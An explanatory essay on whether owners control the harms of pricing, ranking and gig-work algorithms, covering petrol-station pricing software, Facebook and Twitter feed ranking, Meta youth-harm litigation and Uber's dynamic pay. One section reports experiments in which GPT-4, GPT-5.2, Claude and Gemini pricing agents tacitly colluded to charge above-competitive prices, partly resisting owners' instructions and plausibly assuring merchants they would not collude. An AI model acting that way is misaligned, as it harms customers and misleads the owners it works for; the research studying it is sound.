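Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, estimate that margins rose by about 15% on average. Stations without nearby competitors gained nothing, although they should have gained too if the software simply predicted demand better. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40%, which would turn a margin of 8 cents a litre into about 11. An earlier version by Assad and colleagues had found 28% for markets with two stations. Where every station had adopted, stations also became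 more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This pattern looks a lot like the punishment in the simulation.

The evidence is still indirect. The researchers had to guess which firms had adopted a program, and they don't know whether rivals bought the same one. If rivals did, the program could have pooled their data, as American renters allege in lawsuits against the software company RealPage. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any firm they mention.

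The software's developers say that most customers let it run without human intervention. They also advertise profit gains about as large as those the study found, so the station owners presumably expected to earn more, but may not have known that the extra money came from weaker competition.

### Language models that set prices

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, don't need 850,000 rounds of practice. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two copies of GPT-4 in the same kind of simulated market and gave them plain-English prompts to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. Within 300 rounds they charged more than the competitive price. The results depended heavily on the exact wording. A prompt that repeated the profit goal led to nearly monopoly profits, while one noting that lower prices sell more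 products led to an average price of 1.69.

Fish and colleagues repeated the test in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model. Given the prompt that had produced the higher prices, the model charged 1.79 on average and captured about 43% of the possible gain in profit. They also found the tendency, to varying degrees, in Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models.

The models' notes to themselves help explain why. When the researchers replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the model set higher prices. They also instructed the models to prefer early profits to later ones, which should in theory make collusion harder. Prices barely changed, and price wars came up 1.7 times as often in the models' notes. An owner who wanted lower prices could easily have written that instruction and assumed it worked.

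These are still simulations. Airlines including Delta have begun to use generative AI in pricing, but *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that such uses are too recent to provide much public data, and that most experiments pair nearly identical models, while real firms may use different ones. When Fish and colleagues gave each firm a different prompt, both firms still charged more than the competitive price, but the one with the lower price earned more. If firms copy whatever earns their rivals the most, they could end up with the less collusive prompt. Prices would then fall, though not all the way to the competitive price of 1.47.

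### What Twitter's ranking added

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports an audit of Twitter's feed that Milli and colleagues conducted in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users to install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person. The researchers separately collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. The participants then rated all of these tweets in random order, judging how angry the author was, whether a political tweet attacked the other side, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see more like it.

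Tweets in the ranked feed were 0.47 standard deviations angrier than those in the chronological feed. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of chronological ones. For political tweets alone, the gap was 0.75 standard deviations. The ranked tweets were also more hostile to political opponents and left readers feeling worse about those opponents.

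Readers liked the ranked tweets very slightly more than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological political tweets, by 0.18. So the ranking was showing people political posts they said they didn't want, although Twitter's own experiments had found that ranking made people spend more time on the site.

The audit covers one short period, and its volunteers were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. It also doesn't show whether the feed changed anyone's opinions for long. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram that lasted up to three months found no significant effect of the platforms' ranking on how polarised users were.

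Hostility probably survives because people react to it. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that people were much more likely to share posts about political opponents. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), the study that 404 Media described, found that people mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their own values. The posts they replied to fitted much less well, perhaps because they were arguing. In its 2023 code, Twitter gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so a user who argues with a post may get more posts to argue with. Epstein and colleagues haven't yet tested whether this loop is the cause, and their data on how people reacted to posts comes from only 149 users.

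Ranking posts by what users say they want would reduce some of these effects. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's tweets this way, the tweets shown were less angry. But the hostility that disappeared was mostly aimed at the reader's own side, and attacks on the other side remained about as common.

### How testing keeps effects nobody planned

A platform can end up with a lot of anger without its owner intending it. Firms that choose settings through A/B tests, a form of trial and error, keep whichever version scores higher on a metric such as time spent.

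Suppose a team tests 400 small changes over several years. Half make the feed a little angrier and half make it a little calmer. Because people reply to angry posts, 60% of the angrier changes raise the metric, but only 40% of the calmer ones do. The team keeps 120 angrier changes and 80 calmer ones, a net 40 steps toward anger. If each change moves the share of angry posts by 0.1 percentage points, the share rises from 10% to 14%. Nobody on the team has proposed making users angry, and no single test looks alarming. Similarly, poultry breeders selected chickens for fast growth and got many birds that struggled to walk.

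Even researchers who study ranked feeds can guess wrong about what platforms' tests will favour. Milli and colleagues expected the ranked feed to make people happier and less angry, because platforms test for whatever brings users back. Readers did feel happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

Nobody outside Twitter has traced the anger in its feed to particular tests. A model that predicts replies could have produced it without any tests, by learning that people reply to angry posts. Either way, the anger could arise without anyone intending it, and a company that looked only at time spent would consider the result a success.

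### Is keeping a profitable effect the same as choosing it?

A supporter of the owner-power view can argue that a firm chooses any effect it decides to keep. The firm picked the metric, approved the changes and took the money. If the petrol software had cut margins by 15% instead of raising them, the owners would have got rid of it. Similarly, an employer who pays salespeople only by commission and never asks how they sell should expect some of them to lie to customers.

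The lost-control side replies that this owner is steering only profit. The owner would have been just as satisfied with a harmless program that earned as much, so it hasn't chosen the harm. Fish and colleagues imagine a merchant who asks a chatbot whether it will collude with other sellers, is told that it won't, and lets it set prices. Several merchants could do this in good faith and their customers would still overpay.

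The commission example is convincing mainly because everybody knows that commissions tempt people to lie. It depends on what the owner could foresee, which changes over time. A station owner in 2017 could hardly have known that two pricing programs might learn to punish each other's price cuts, but a large chain that buys such software today has had years to read about it. The chain could also run its own simulation, since each of Calvano and colleagues' sessions took only a few seconds of computing. The result might not be conclusive, because the programs' behaviour depended so much on their partners, but a chain that doesn't try has a weak claim to ignorance. Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department made a similar point in May 2026, when he said that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

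Most of the disagreement goes away once a station owner learns why margins have risen, because the owner can then go back to setting prices by hand. In the small German markets, margins rose only when every station had adopted the software, so one owner could probably end the effect alone, which none of the thirty funds in the market panic could do. The owner would lose some income but would presumably survive, since they managed without the software before 2017. An owner who knows the effect and keeps using the software is choosing the high price, even though they never designed it.

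Owners may be less willing to act on prices than on anger in a feed. The profit from pricing comes from the harm to customers, so the owner can't remove the harm and keep the profit. A feed's owner may be able to reduce anger and stay as profitable. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Piccardi and others that moved hostile posts lower on Twitter without reducing how much people liked and shared. If the change also doesn't reduce time spent or advertising income, a platform that knows about the hostility could reduce it without losing much money.

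It can be hard to say when a firm "knows" about an effect, since an analyst may find it years before any executive hears of it. Outsiders can seldom work out the date unless internal documents leak, as Facebook's did.

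## Leaked documents on known harms and rejected changes to ranking

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal documents before she left the company in 2021. The Wall Street Journal used them that September for a series called the Facebook Files, and other news organisations later obtained versions with names removed. Many of the documents have dates, so outsiders can work out roughly when people at Facebook learned of an effect and what they did next. The best-documented case is a change to the News Feed's ranking in January 2018.

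### A new objective for the feed

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook fell through 2017, and people were writing fewer posts about their own lives. Hagey and Horwitz reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that staff feared users might eventually leave. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that teams had studied the decline but "never really figured out" the cause. Their best guess was that professional video had crowded out posts from friends.

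Facebook responded with a new metric, "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Staff had little more than a month to decide how much each kind of interaction should count, according to an internal note that Metz describes in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful. They also used experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments to predict how much more the authors would post. These were the weights for the first half of 2018:

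| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A significant comment had at least about five different words. Hagey and Horwitz give slightly different figures for events, with 5 points for replying to an invitation and 30 for an RSVP. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number that depended on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

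Even after that discount, a stranger's long comment was worth 9 points. Suppose a friend's wedding photo gets 150 likes from people who know her, each counted in full, for 150 points. Strangers give a news story only 20 likes but write 30 long comments arguing about it, so it earns 20 × 0.3 + 30 × 30 × 0.3 = 276 points. A feed that favours posts likely to earn many points will tend to rank the news story above the photo.

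Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, presented the change as a sacrifice for users' well-being and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. He didn't mention the company's worry about falling engagement. The change slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users.

By April 2018 staff had found that the new metric was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by the end of September Facebook was mixing in more video in 11 countries. The company could therefore notice an unwanted effect and adjust the ranking within months, at least when the effect was on usage.

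### What publishers, parties and researchers told Facebook

In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed article called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care did much worse. Peretti said his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform."

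Peretti was hardly neutral, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But Facebook's own researchers found something similar. That November, a memo reported that posts linking to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and sites got more clicks when their comments were more negative. This doesn't establish that anger caused the clicks, because a widely read article will also attract more critics. The memo still warned that some publishers would exploit the incentive.

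Political parties in Europe told Facebook that its ranking had led them to post more negative content. In an internal report of April 2019, two researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team blamed the ranking for its shift from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These are the parties' own accounts, and a party might prefer to blame Facebook for its negative posts. Similar complaints from Taiwan and India make the effect more believable, though they don't measure its size.

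### The reshare boost

Facebook's researchers also found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. In April 2019, one data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", posts that reach people who neither know nor follow the original author. Others later focused on "downstream MSI", a part of the ranking that predicted how many shares and comments a post would get as it passed from person to person and raised the post's score accordingly.

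Suppose Facebook predicts that showing Ana a post will produce 2 points from her own reactions and 10 more from people further down the chain. The post scores 12 and ranks above a friend's holiday photo that scores 6. If engineers remove the downstream prediction, the post scores 2 and falls below the photo, without anyone having to read the post or decide whether it is true.

Removing the prediction for political and health posts reduced false content in early tests, and Facebook adopted the change for those topics in the spring of 2020. But the software used to recognise such posts missed many of them in countries at risk of violence. Facebook's internal note *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* therefore proposed a month-long test of removing the prediction for all content in most of those countries. It also proposed testing two other changes there: slowing down posts that were spreading fast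 and demoting deep reshares. Each change would apply to 1% of users, with another 1% as a control group, and staff would measure engagement as well as misinformation.

In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, briefed Zuckerberg on several proposals, including a wider removal of the downstream boost. She then wrote to colleagues, "Mark doesn't think we could go broad". She added that he was open to testing it, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

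This is the most important document in the case for owner power because it records who refused and on what condition. But it is Stepanov's summary of a conversation, and Zuckerberg refused to launch the change if it would reduce engagement, rather than in all circumstances. In August 2021, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

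### The anger reaction

In 2017, Facebook began giving each of its five emoji reactions, including "love" and "angry", five times the weight of a like when ranking posts. A staff member soon asked whether this would favour controversial posts over agreeable ones, in a message that Nieman Lab (2021) reproduced. Another suspected that it would help spam and clickbait, and a colleague replied that this was possible.

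*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) traces how the weight changed. Facebook cut it to four for all the reactions in 2018. In 2019, its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news. That July, staff began circulating a proposal to cut the weight of several reactions to that of a like or to zero. The proposal was stopped at the last minute, and a staff member later wrote that "the voice of caution won out". Facebook lowered the weight of all the reactions to 1.5 in 2020, then set "angry" to zero that September.

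After the change to the anger weight, data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active on Facebook as before. The anger weight may not explain all of the improvement, because other weights changed at about the same time: "love" and "sad" rose to 2, and single-character comments no longer counted. But if the changes together did not reduce activity, their opponents had been protecting engagement that was not at risk.

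Some critics thought the newspapers had exaggerated the role of anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* pointed out that all five new reactions had the same weight and called the result an unintended consequence. The Cato Institute noted that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". In one week of 2020, people clicked "angry" 429 million times, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. At the original weights, "angry" would have supplied under 2% of the points from those three.

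This is a good reply to the idea that Facebook intended to make people angry. It is less relevant to the effect on particular posts, since a post with 1,000 angry reactions and nothing else would still have scored as high as one with 5,000 likes. Zuckerberg once encouraged users to click "angry" on things they disliked, which would have made Facebook show them more of the same.

Even after staff identified bad posts, they couldn't always reduce their reach. Facebook usually halved such a post's score. The average score was a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. Halving a score that high still left the post at the top of the feed. So for some time, apparently without Facebook knowing, the method failed on the posts that were spreading fastest. This episode supports the lost-control view, although a cap on scores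 would presumably have been easy to add once someone found the problem.

### Documents from the youth-harm cases

Lawsuits have since added many more documents. American school districts are suing Facebook's parent, Meta, along with TikTok, Snap and Google's YouTube over harm to young people. Their lawyers quoted hundreds of internal messages and studies in *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). The lawyers chose the quotations to win a case, so the brief is better evidence of what individuals at Meta wrote than of what the company as a whole believed.

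Some of the quotations describe harm to teenagers that nobody seems to have wanted. Bullying, violence and content about suicide and self-injury were each more than twice as common in what teenagers saw as in what the average user saw. One employee wrote that optimising for sessions, or visits to the app, "just naturally distributes more harm to teenagers." Another wrote that the feed consistently sent suicide and self-injury content to teenagers "and nobody has noticed."

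Part of the problem came from scoring posts one at a time. A Meta witness agreed that a page of dieting tips shown to a teenage girl could do harm even though it would break no rule. A system that scores each tip separately cannot account for the nineteen others it has already shown her. Staff knew that companies including Baidu and Alibaba had successfully used methods that rank a whole list together. A witness said that a significant reason Meta hadn't solved the problem was that it was difficult to make safety changes that might reduce growth or daily use.

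Meta also let ranking changes worsen a safety measure by up to 0.24% for teenagers but only 0.1% for users in general. The limit for teenagers might be looser partly because there are fewer of them, which makes measurements noisier. But somebody at Meta set both limits, so the company had decided to accept any harm within them.

The documents on three other features describe what staff proposed and what became of it:

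- **Hidden like counts.** Meta's researchers found that hiding the number of likes on Instagram made people significantly less likely to feel worse about themselves. Tests in 2020 showed a 1% loss of advertising revenue and a 0.29% loss of time spent. Zuckerberg was "unconvinced" that a full launch would be positive. Meta released it in 2021 as a setting that users had to find, and 0.72% of them turned it on.
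- **Break reminders.** The team behind "Take a Break", which prompts people to stop after 20 minutes, wanted to test it as a default for new teenage users. Leadership wouldn't allow the test, because switching off such a feature later would look bad. Meta made it optional, having predicted that more than 99% of teenagers wouldn't use it. Adoption was 0.45%.
- **Quiet hours.** Safety teams had proposed ways to silence notifications since 2017. "Quiet Mode" arrived in 2023, again as an option, and 0.26% of Instagram users adopted it.

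When Meta launched Take a Break, it announced that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. This is compatible with the low adoption figure. If 450 people in 100,000 turn on a reminder and 405 of them keep it on, 90% of those who set it have kept it, but only about 0.4% of the 100,000 are using it.

Zuckerberg also cancelled a meeting about photo filters that imitate cosmetic surgery and later vetoed a proposal about them. According to the Washington State Attorney General's Office, Meta had consulted 21 independent experts, and Instagram's head of public policy told him they were "nearly unanimous on the harm here." The filters have nothing to do with ranking, but the episode is further evidence that Zuckerberg could refuse a change.

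Meta's executives also knew that some people struggled to control their use of its apps. The Markup's *We're basically pushers* (2026) recounts the plaintiffs' claims that Meta's researchers classed 3.1% of Facebook users as having severe problems, and that Zuckerberg remarked that 3% of billions was still millions of people. Insurance Journal's *Zuckerberg Was Warned on Social Media Addiction, Filing Says* (2023) describes a filing that alleges staff warned him personally that the company was not on track with its well-being work.

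The plaintiffs make especially detailed allegations against Meta and similar ones against the other companies. The 2023 filing says TikTok's parent, ByteDance, knew that young people were more easily drawn into dangerous viral challenges because they overestimate their ability to cope with risk. Google rejects the comparison with Meta. After a Los Angeles jury found both companies negligent in March 2026, Google's spokesman called YouTube "a responsibly built streaming platform, not a social media site", according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026).

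### Did Facebook know, have a fix and refuse it?

The argument that the platform's owner holds power is that Facebook knew its ranking was spreading harmful posts and, to protect engagement, rejected a change that would have helped, so it was in control.

Facebook learned more about the problem over time. James Barnes, a former employee, told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had become so complex that the company didn't understand how the 2018 change might backfire. The early questions about emoji reactions show that some staff saw part of the risk, but nobody seems to have predicted that Polish parties would rewrite their posts. By the end of 2018, a senior official had Peretti's email and researchers had written about outrage. Zuckerberg had certainly heard about the problem by April 2020.

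| | January 2018 | April 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Did Facebook choose the objective? | Yes | Yes |
| Could it foresee the effect? | In part | Yes |
| Had it learned of the effect? | No | Yes |
| Could it change the effect at a bearable cost? | Not yet clear what to change | Yes for politics and health, probably for the rest |

This case therefore supports the lost-control view somewhat in early 2018 and the owner-power view much more strongly two years later.

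The evidence that the fix worked was good but incomplete. Removing the downstream boost had reduced misinformation on politics and health, and staff wanted to test its effect on everything else. One colleague asked whether American data would hold in countries at risk of violence, and received only partial evidence from places such as Sri Lanka and Ethiopia. This uncertainty was a stronger reason to run the test than to rule out, before seeing the results, any launch that reduced engagement.

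Staff also disagreed about what Facebook should do. During the debate over the anger weight, one employee called anger a "core human emotion", and another argued that angry posts might be essential to protests against corrupt governments. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin concluded in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* that employees thought ranking was too complex to ever get right. If they were right, Facebook could never have removed every harmful effect, but it could lower one weight without perfecting the feed. Executives also often make decisions when their staff disagree.

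Facebook also refused changes for reasons other than engagement. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin's *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash* describes a post from August 2019 in which an employee wrote that Facebook had dropped an update favouring high-quality news because it feared accusations of bias against conservatives. Facebook had earlier denied withholding any feed change because of how it would affect one party. If the employee was right, the company was yielding to political pressure but still deciding what the feed would promote.

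Facebook could comfortably have borne the costs it measured. Its revenue in 2020 was about $86 billion, so even if hiding likes had cost 1% of that, the loss would have been about $860 million. For the downstream boost, Stepanov's summary gives Zuckerberg's condition but no estimate of the cost.

Facebook could also be wrong about how a change would affect revenue. When researchers switched some users to a chronological feed, advertising revenue rose, perhaps because people scrolled past more advertisements while looking for something interesting. An owner that rejects a fix because of a mistaken forecast has less control than it thinks, but it can correct the mistake by running an experiment, and Facebook ran experiments constantly.

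Ortutay (2021), in *Facebook internal documents show a company struggling to protect users*, wrote that "Facebook the company is losing control of Facebook the product". The article also reports that Zuckerberg held a majority of the voting shares and controlled the board. Part of the loss it describes is Facebook's failure to win back young people, who found the site boring and misleading and were being courted by rivals such as TikTok. No company controls whether teenagers find it dull, so this failure is different from being unable to change a ranking weight.

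### The companies' replies

Facebook said that critics were "cherry-picking selective quotes" and that a few documents out of millions could not support fair conclusions. This is a reasonable warning about any single message, since an angry comment by one engineer doesn't establish what executives believed. Many of the documents in the youth-harm cases were also still under seal when the plaintiffs filed their brief, according to Politico's *Court filing alleges staff at social media giants compared their platforms to drugs*. Facebook's objection is less convincing when applied to the ranking weights, which were settings in a live system, or to Zuckerberg's own testimony. He answered yes under oath when asked whether Meta knew that problematic use was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users.

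That testimony appears in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), in a related case brought by 29 state attorneys general. Meta argued that social media addiction is not an established diagnosis, and that some employees' beliefs can't be attributed to the executives who spoke for the company. The judge found enough evidence of what Zuckerberg and two other executives may have personally known for a jury to consider. At that stage a judge must read the evidence in the light most favourable to the party opposing the motion, so she did not find that Meta's platforms are addictive or that its executives lied.

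Facebook's other main reply was that it didn't cause the divisions in society. In a 2021 memo to staff, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, the company argued that polarisation in America began rising decades before social media, and that polarisation had fallen in some other countries where Facebook was popular. Both points are good evidence that Facebook wasn't the main cause. The later experiments that found no significant effect on polarisation also support Facebook's reply. But a feed can show people more misinformation without changing how they vote, and Facebook's own data scientists measured a fall in misinformation after the weights changed.

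The memo also defended the 2018 change as based on research on well-being, and said the company had refined it since. It listed emergency measures from the 2020 election, some of which Facebook kept, such as no longer recommending political groups. Elsewhere the company said it had spent $13 billion on safety and security and had more than 40,000 people working on them. Facebook did make many fixes, including the changes to the anger weight and to downstream MSI for politics and health.

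These fixes are evidence against the claims that the company was indifferent and that nobody could steer the feed. About fourteen months passed between the first proposal to cut the anger weight to as little as zero and Facebook's decision to do so.

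## "The algorithm decided": the excuse in accounts of platform work

Facebook's leaked documents name people who refused to change the ranking, but a driver who loses an account or sees pay fall rarely learns who was responsible. The driver finds out through the app, and support staff may add only that the system made the decision. Many researchers who study platform work think this answer is an excuse that shields the people who run the firm from blame.

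### Buying time and getting work

Their suspicion comes from labour process theory, a Marxist account of work that Harry Braverman revived in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). An employer who hires someone to sort parcels for eight hours has bought only the worker's time, and how many parcels get sorted depends on what managers can get the worker to do. Braverman argued that managers therefore take the planning away from workers and leave them with simple tasks that are easy to teach and check.

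Critics replied that workers resist. In *Contested Terrain* (1979), the economist Richard Edwards described how employers had changed their methods of control in response to that resistance. Under personal control, an owner or foreman gives orders face to face. Under technical control, machinery sets the pace, as on an assembly line. Bureaucratic control relies on written rules, job grades and promotions. The excuse is much older than the software, because a worker who can't keep up with an assembly line seems to be struggling against the conveyor belt, even though a manager chose its speed.

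A factory owner loses money when a paid worker stands idle, but Uber pays its British drivers only from the moment they set off to collect a passenger, so the driver bears the cost of idle time. Uber still needs drivers to be in the right place and to accept trips they might prefer to refuse.

### Six mechanisms

Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020), in *Algorithms at Work*, extended Edwards's account to software. As the review *Algorithmic Management* summarises it, they found that algorithms do three jobs that bosses have always done, using two mechanisms for each:

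| Job | Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directing | Restricting | The app hides the passenger's fare from the driver |
| | Recommending | A map shows drivers where fares are high, so that they go there |
| Evaluating | Recording | The app logs a courier's route and the time of each delivery |
| | Rating | Passengers give the driver stars |
| Disciplining | Replacing | The platform closes an account and offers the trips to other drivers |
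| | Rewarding | A courier who completes 50 deliveries in a week gets a bonus |

Workers often can't tell whether a mechanism is operating. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) quotes an Uber driver who wondered, after declining two trips, whether the system was now ignoring him. He thought he had better accept the next one whether it suited him or not. The app may not have been ignoring him, but the suspicion was enough to change his behaviour.

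*Algorithmic Management in the Platform Economy* (Stark and Pais, 2021) argues that platforms deliberately create this uncertainty by constantly changing their terms and scoring. Workers in a large mid-century factory, by contrast, could look up the wage scale and predict their next promotion. The uncertainty helps the platform, but a firm might also change its rules often because it is still working out which ones it wants.

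### The algorithm as an alibi

Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark (a different Stark from Pais's co-author) studied Uber drivers for nine months for *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (2016). They concluded that Uber controlled drivers partly by knowing things the drivers didn't, and partly by invoking technology and algorithms to justify the relationship. One example is surge pricing, which raises fares when passengers outnumber drivers. Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, said in 2013, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." But Uber had written the formula, and people there could change the price. In 2014 the company agreed with New York's attorney general to cap surge prices during emergencies.

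The excuse also helps platforms legally. Many platforms say that their workers are independent contractors, and Stark and Pais point out that open supervision would damage this claim. A platform whose manager orders a driver to work on Saturday night looks like an employer, but one that shows the driver a map turning red that night appears only to be providing information, even if the effect is the same.

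Customer ratings make the excuse more convincing. Suppose a driver has 100 ratings that average 4.62 stars, and a passenger annoyed by a traffic jam gives two stars. The average drops to 4.59, below the cut-off of 4.6, and the app closes the driver's account. The passenger only meant to complain about one trip. Support staff can say that customers gave the ratings, and an engineer can say that the software just applied the cut-off. Both statements are true, but somebody at the firm chose 4.6. Stark and Pais describe such arrangements as feedback loops in which accountability can be "deflected and denied" at every point.

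### Crumple zones and accountability sinks

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. American safety investigators blamed the human operator, who had been looking at her phone, and also criticised Uber's supervision of its operators. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The operator was partly at fault, so this isn't a pure case, but she alone was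 held criminally responsible.

Dan Davies, a former bank analyst, introduced the accountability sink in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). It is an arrangement that prevents the complaints of people affected by a decision from reaching anyone who could change it. When an airline cancels a flight, for instance, passengers shout at the gate staff, who can't change the company's policy, and the managers who wrote the policy never hear them.

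Any of these ideas could apply to a wrongly closed Uber account. If an executive who approved the cut-off blames the software, that is an alibi. If the firm blames a junior reviewer who had 30 seconds per case, the reviewer is a moral crumple zone. If the driver's appeals get only automatic replies, the appeals process is an accountability sink, which can happen without anyone lying or taking the blame.

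The sink matters most for the question of control because it keeps information from the owner. An executive whose complaints department is a sink may not know what is happening, whereas one with an alibi may know exactly.

### Who gained from Uber's dynamic pricing

If "the algorithm decided" is mainly an excuse, giving the algorithm more decisions should tend to benefit its owner. Uber's change to how it pays British drivers provides a test. Their fares used to depend on time and distance, and Uber kept a fixed share, at first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 Uber began to introduce dynamic pricing, under which software sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. The software uses the place, the time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose. Uber also removed passengers' fares from drivers' earnings reports and bars drivers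 from asking passengers what they paid.

Binns and colleagues got around this by working with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit organisation that helps drivers use their legal right to copies of their data. They collected the records of 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. After adjusting for inflation, but before costs such as fuel and insurance, average hourly pay changed as follows:

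| Hours counted | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All time available for work | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Only trips and driving to pickups | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Most of the loss therefore came from extra waiting. In most months after the start of 2023, drivers spent more time waiting for work than carrying passengers. Of the 114 drivers with records for the whole period, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more.

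Uber's average share of the fare stayed at 25%, as the company says. But the median rose to 29%, and on some trips Uber kept more than half. It also took a larger percentage of expensive fares, which an average of percentages doesn't show. If one passenger pays £10 and another pays £30, a flat 25% gives Uber £10 in total. If Uber takes 10% of the cheap fare and 40% of the expensive one, its average share is still 25%, but it gets £13.

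The amount Uber kept per hour of trip time, after paying the driver, rose 38%, from £8.47 in 2020–22 to £11.70 in 2023–24. This isn't profit, since Uber has other costs. Binns and colleagues don't mention adjusting these figures for inflation, which was high in those years, so the real increase may have been much smaller.

The drivers in the study sought help from a campaigning organisation, so they may also have had worse experiences than most of Britain's about 100,000 Uber drivers. Binns and colleagues don't claim that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay, because the number of drivers, passenger demand and traffic also changed. The changes in how Uber split each fare are easier to attribute to dynamic pricing.

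A foundation associated with Worker Info Exchange has since brought a collective claim against Uber. According to WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie (art. 3:305A BW)*, a preliminary report by the consultancy Oxera found that automated decisions had reduced the hourly earnings of 48% of the Dutch drivers in its data. In Britain, 66.7% of drivers lost income, on average £5,337 a year. These are a claimant's estimates, and even they imply that about half of the Dutch drivers had no loss in hourly earnings.

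One driver told the researchers that a passenger had paid £64 and he had received £32. "The algorithm decided" may accurately describe that trip, since nobody at Uber chose how to split individual fares. But people at Uber decided to abandon the fixed share and to stop showing drivers the fare. In early 2024 the company's chief executive told investors that the focus was "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on drivers' behaviour.

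Uber could also find out what the new system did overall. Binns and colleagues trained statistical models to predict pay from more than 60 facts about each trip. Models trained on 2022 data failed completely on 2023 trips, which suggests that drivers' old knowledge had become much less useful. But models trained on 2023 data predicted 2024 pay well, so the new system followed fairly stable patterns, and Uber had far more data than the researchers to learn them from.

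It is less clear whether anyone designed the larger cut on expensive trips. Software that raises fares where passengers will pay more, and lowers pay where drivers will accept less, could produce it without an explicit instruction. But Uber could check its own records for the pattern in an afternoon, so it would be hard to argue that the company couldn't know.

### What Uber told the Amsterdam courts

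When drivers challenged the closure of their accounts, Uber said that people had made the decisions. European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone and entitles that person to meaningful information about the logic involved. Neither rule would have applied to Uber if people had made the decisions.

The Amsterdam district court accepted Uber's account in 2021, but this is weak evidence that Uber's reviewers did much. Under Dutch civil procedure, a court generally treats one side's statement as established if the other side doesn't properly contest it (EU Law Analysis, 2021).

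The Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which found the Kraków team's reviews largely symbolic, held in April 2023 that the decisions on three of the four drivers were solely automated, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. Uber had to tell those drivers which factors had counted against them and how much weight each had. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the ruling, Metikoš (2023) explains that a human review counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision.

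Metikoš also criticises the court for limiting the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. Software can play a crucial part in a decision even if a person makes the final choice, and the driver then has just as much reason to want an explanation. The limit also gives firms a reason to add a human reviewer, or to exaggerate what an existing one does. The EU's Platform Work Directive gives them another reason to say that a human decided to close an account, because it requires a human to make that decision.

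Sterling reported that Uber again pointed to human reviews when the Dutch regulator fined it in 2026. Its chief executive had attributed high fares to the market and an algorithm, while the company attributed closed accounts to people. Each explanation reduced Uber's responsibility. Both can be true, because a firm can automate its prices and still review its dismissals. But a firm's statement about who decided is poor evidence when the firm benefits from the answer.

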